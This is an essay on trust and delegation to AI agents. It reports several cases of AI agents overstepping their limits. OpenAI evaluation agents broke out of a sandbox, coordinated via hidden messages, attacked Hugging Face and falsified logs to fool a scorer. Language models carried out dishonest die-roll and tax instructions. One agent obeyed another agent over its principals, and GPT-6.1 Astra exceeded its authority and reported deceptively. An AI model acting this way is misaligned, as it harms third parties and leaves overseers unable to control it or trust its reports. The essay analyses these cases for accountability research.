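*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, bases the amount of oversight on such features of the task. When people can easily verify the result, as with a formal proof, they can use what the framework calls "trustless" delegation. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so it needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive supervision. Tasks that can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a database, call for stricter limits on the delegate's authority than reversible ones, such as drafting the email or marking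 the database for deletion.

The framework also borrows from research on human organisations, including the idea of a span of control, which is the number of workers a manager can supervise effectively. Companies that use many agents need to know how many one expert can oversee without becoming exhausted or missing too many mistakes. The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that the number may be very small if the expert has to approve every action, since the testers missed most of the dangerous commands from a single agent. Another idea, from the economics of contracts, is that when a task is important enough to need close monitoring, the cost of supervising an agent may make it cheaper to hire a person.

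Most of this is sensible advice about reliance, but the framework is a proposal, and its usefulness still has to be tested in practice. Its "trust calibration" is much the same as calibrated reliance, which is hardest to achieve for the tasks that would go to highly trusted delegates under the framework. A manager who can't easily tell good research from bad also has trouble finding out how often an agent's research is good.

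She has a similar problem with a human researcher whose work she can't assess, but he can promise to report failed experiments as well as successful ones, and to tell her when a result looks doubtful. If she relies on him to keep that promise, she trusts him in Hawley's sense. To rely on an agent in the same way, she would need evidence that it reports its failures when nobody is checking. She could plant known failures in its work and see how many it reports, but this would only test its reporting of failures she had thought of.

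## Capable agents that overstep or obey too readily

A human researcher who promises to report failed experiments can also refuse an order to hide them. An AI agent may obey such an order, or it may disregard the limits its user has set. Both are failures of disposition, and in some of the best-documented examples the agents had all the ability they needed.

### Instructions that make cheating easier

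In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied how delegation affects honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported the results, earning one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

The researchers assigned 597 people at random to report the rolls themselves or to have a program do it, with instructions in one of three forms:

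| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program fitted to examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

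Someone who writes rules has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a 6 when the die shows a 2, while someone who chooses examples or turns a dial can get the same result without stating it. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating feel less wrong, because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. In another experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as those in the table.

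According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, at most half of those who cheated using the dial cheated as much as they could. The others chose a setting in between and may not have pictured any particular false report. The experiment can't distinguish people who wanted a lie from those who didn't think about how the program would make its profit.

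It also doesn't show that people ask for worse behaviour from machines than from each other. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own account. Instructions meant for a person did not clearly differ from those meant for a language model.

### Delegates that carry out dishonest orders

The larger difference was in what the delegates did. The researchers recruited 975 more people to act on the instructions and offered them a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. People and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, people complied 42 per cent of the time and GPT-4 93 per cent.

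The team then tried to replicate the result with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare it, knowing that 35 per cent of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. Human delegates carried out 26 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions, and GPT-4 carried out 61 per cent. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also complied more often than not in both games. The gap persisted when the researchers gave people the instructions written for machines and vice versa, so differences in wording don't explain it.

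Warnings helped, and a flat ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions helped more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. A company could add such a ban automatically, but only for the kinds of cheating it had thought of. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may refuse more often. However, GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain.

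If a good disposition is only a tendency to do what the delegator asks within the limits she sets, GPT-4 had one, even though the Red Cross would have lost money as a result. In a further experiment, participants could choose a delegate after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest delegates, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A consistent record can therefore attract users who want a delegate that will cheat. A delegate that sometimes disobeys protects other people, and more than half of the human delegates gave up a bonus rather than cheat in full.

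### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though no person had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone and offline on a program with one particular flaw, and to prove its success by retrieving a hidden piece of text.

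OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and found routes to the internet and a place to leave one another messages. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

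Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents had already worked out the hidden text, but they assumed in their reasoning that the automatic scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not raise their scores.

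The agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw, and agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, so misunderstood limits do not explain the attack. One agent paused after noting that it should not harm real systems. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued as if someone in charge had given permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

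The agent that paused went against the people who had set its task but followed an order from another agent that had no authority to give it. Training it to be more obedient would not have been enough, because it was already too willing to obey an agent it should not have obeyed.

It is much less certain why the agents acted as they did than what they did to Hugging Face. An agent's written reasoning may not show what produced its behaviour. The investigators also had only six days on OpenAI's premises and had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, to read most of the records. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and the investigators warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

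### A model that gave up less and overstepped more

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. In internal tests, it sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it also showed more deceptive behaviour than the earlier model. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation and gave no new date.

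The same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop short when a task gets hard. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain finds it difficult to strike a balance between an agent that pushes through obstacles and one that stays within its permitted scope. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Most users would see persistence as part of competence, but an agent that almost never reports failure may not stop where it should.

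The news reports give no rates, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would have met these problems. Neither does an earlier METR report on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the METR report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tasks the agents had done without trouble.

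### Whether a trained disposition is a ground for trust

A user who knows about these events has to count on an agent to be capable, and also to stay within the limits she sets, report honestly, and stop when a task can't be done. These further expectations might seem to be the ones that trust in the full sense requires.

OpenAI's response suggests that delegating to an agent can be described more plainly as predicting what it will do, as a driver predicts that her brakes will work. The company is changing its training to reward agents that recognise a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. If tests then showed one unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks, a developer could publish that figure beside the rate of wrong answers, and a user could consider both when deciding whether to delegate.

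Such a figure is not evidence of good will, an interest in keeping up a relationship, or a commitment, which Baier, Hardin and Hawley respectively looked for. Wijk and colleagues do report that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". This looks a little like good will, but it was directed at other agents and helped the attack spread.

An agent that writes "I'll ask before I send anything" seems to come closer to what Hawley required, since it has told the user what to expect. A defender could add that a person's promise also deserves belief only if he usually keeps his word. But if even an unreliable person breaks such a promise, the user can rightly complain, and he owes her amends. If the agent sends an email without asking, the user learns only that its statements are a poor guide to its actions.

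The agents that refused to join the attack are the best evidence for the other side. One wrote that the break-in was clearly unethical and that it would not take part, which no brake could do. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader asked for the names of such agents so that people could honour them. But about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model, so those that refused were probably copies of others that joined. When we praise a person for refusing, we assume that she will show the same character the next time she is tempted. If a program refuses in one run and attacks in another, a single refusal is weak evidence of what it will do next.

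The agents' behavior also varied greatly with their surroundings. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when run with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT. People also behave better under supervision, but we would hesitate to call someone trustworthy if their restraint depended on it so heavily. A test of an agent's disposition is therefore informative to a user only if its conditions resemble those in which she will use the agent. A good result then justifies calibrated reliance on the agent to stay within its limits, just as a good result in a test of accuracy justifies calibrated reliance on its answers. This second kind of reliability is valuable, but it still isn't trust in the full sense.

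### Betrayal and failure

The agents put a lot of work into deceiving the automatic scorer. They developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and investigators found altered entries, all of them small tests, in about 7 per cent of the records. Yet Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

Betrayal requires that one party was entitled to count on the other. It can happen without deception, since a friend can betray someone openly. Hugging Face had no dealings with the agents before they attacked it. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, and it counted mainly on those barriers.

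The false reports from GPT-6.1 Astra are closer to betrayal, because a user has to be able to believe an agent's account of its own work. If a human assistant falsely claimed to have made a backup, the user could resent the lie and demand an explanation, and she might feel the same about the agent. But training that happened to reward reports for looking complete could produce false ones without ill will or a broken promise. An agent can also write an apology, but it has nothing of its own to make amends with.

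On present evidence, agents fail the people who rely on them but do not betray them. Unlike worn brakes, however, an agent can write down the limit it is about to cross, which gives developers a chance to catch the problem and train the agent differently.

### Who answers for the result

If an agent can't answer for what it does, people have to. A participant who turned the dial towards profit chose the setting and kept the money, even though he could say that he never asked for a lie. A human delegate who cheats when told to takes on part of the blame, but GPT-4 can't, so all of it falls on the user and the company that supplied the program. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the press release that society must confront what it means to "share moral responsibility with machines", though "share" may be the wrong word if machines can't bear any.

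Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI were responsible for the choices that led to it. They ran very capable agents with reduced safeguards on tasks that some of the agents could not solve. They had also unintentionally rewarded similar cheating during earlier training.

OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It made the connection on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

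Ignorance excuses a company only if it could not reasonably have found out. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. The company had such monitors in July, though it has improved them since, and it did not run them on these tests.

OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and changed its rules. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September, an agent running on a model other than GPT-6.1 Astra reached a public chatbot from a training run that should have been offline. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. This was far quicker than in July, but too slow under the new rule if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. Hugging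 Face and the public can hold the company to such a rule, but they have no way to hold its agents accountable.

### The reasons behind an order

People who delegate may also contribute to an agent's mistakes by telling it what to do but not why. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) distinguishes "cybernetic" language, which directs action, from "epistemic" language, which builds understanding. The instruction "Make the text bigger" only directs action. When Lumbroso had AI agents build a phone app, he told them that the text was too small because people had to take in the screen in about a second. The agents could apply that reason to later choices he had not mentioned.

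Lumbroso argues that a delegate who is given an order without the reason for it can't tell which departures from the order would serve its purpose and which would defeat it. The child in Baier's example can bring the letter home when he finds the mailbox sealed, because he knows what posting a letter is for. If his parent had told him only to walk to the corner and push the envelope through a slot, he couldn't have known what to do when the slot was sealed.

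He also wants agents to explain their own reasons by recording, for each important choice, the condition that would have changed it. An agent that picks a login method for an app might record that it would choose another if the security team needed to be able to lock out a user immediately. Someone could then add that requirement, have the same model redo the task from scratch, and see whether the choice changes. Such records easily go wrong. All ten that Lumbroso checked in his own projects described how hard the decision would be to change, not what would justify changing it.

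He acknowledges that his evidence is thin. The examples come from his own work, without a comparison group, and he has not yet run the test. He also cites a review of 23 experiments in which giving people a reason for a request slightly to moderately improved their engagement and performance, but he doesn't claim that the result carries over to machines.

Explaining the purpose of the task might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because agents joined it even when their reasoning described it as outside their task. OpenAI could have told them that it wanted to measure one skill and that a faked pass would be useless, but the investigations do not show whether this would have stopped them. In the die-roll experiments, some users stated their purpose clearly, writing that they wanted as much money as possible and asking the model to cheat. Knowing the purpose of an order helps a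 delegate see when the order no longer applies, but it does not ensure that the delegate will then stop, or that it will refuse when the purpose is bad.

Suppose a security firm sends an employee to test whether she can pick the lock on a client's door, and she finds the door welded shut. She knows the client wants to learn about the lock, so she reports the weld. She doesn't break into another company's office to find out how her boss will grade the test. If a colleague told her to break in, she would ask who had authorised it. If her boss told her to record a pass anyway, she could refuse.

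Plenty of employees would give in, as many of the paid delegates did. The freedom to depart from instructions also lets people act on bad reasons. Lumbroso describes a study of courts in Virginia, where judges could follow or ignore a recommendation for a lighter punishment without explaining why. Among defendants with the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those they gave white defendants.

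Still, the employee's agreement is worth having partly because she can refuse. When she takes the job, she accepts an obligation to test the lock honestly, and both her boss and the client can hold her to it. A developer could train an agent to stop at the welded door, and tests might show that it nearly always does. The client would then have good reason to rely on the agent's report, but if the report were false, he would have to complain to the firm.
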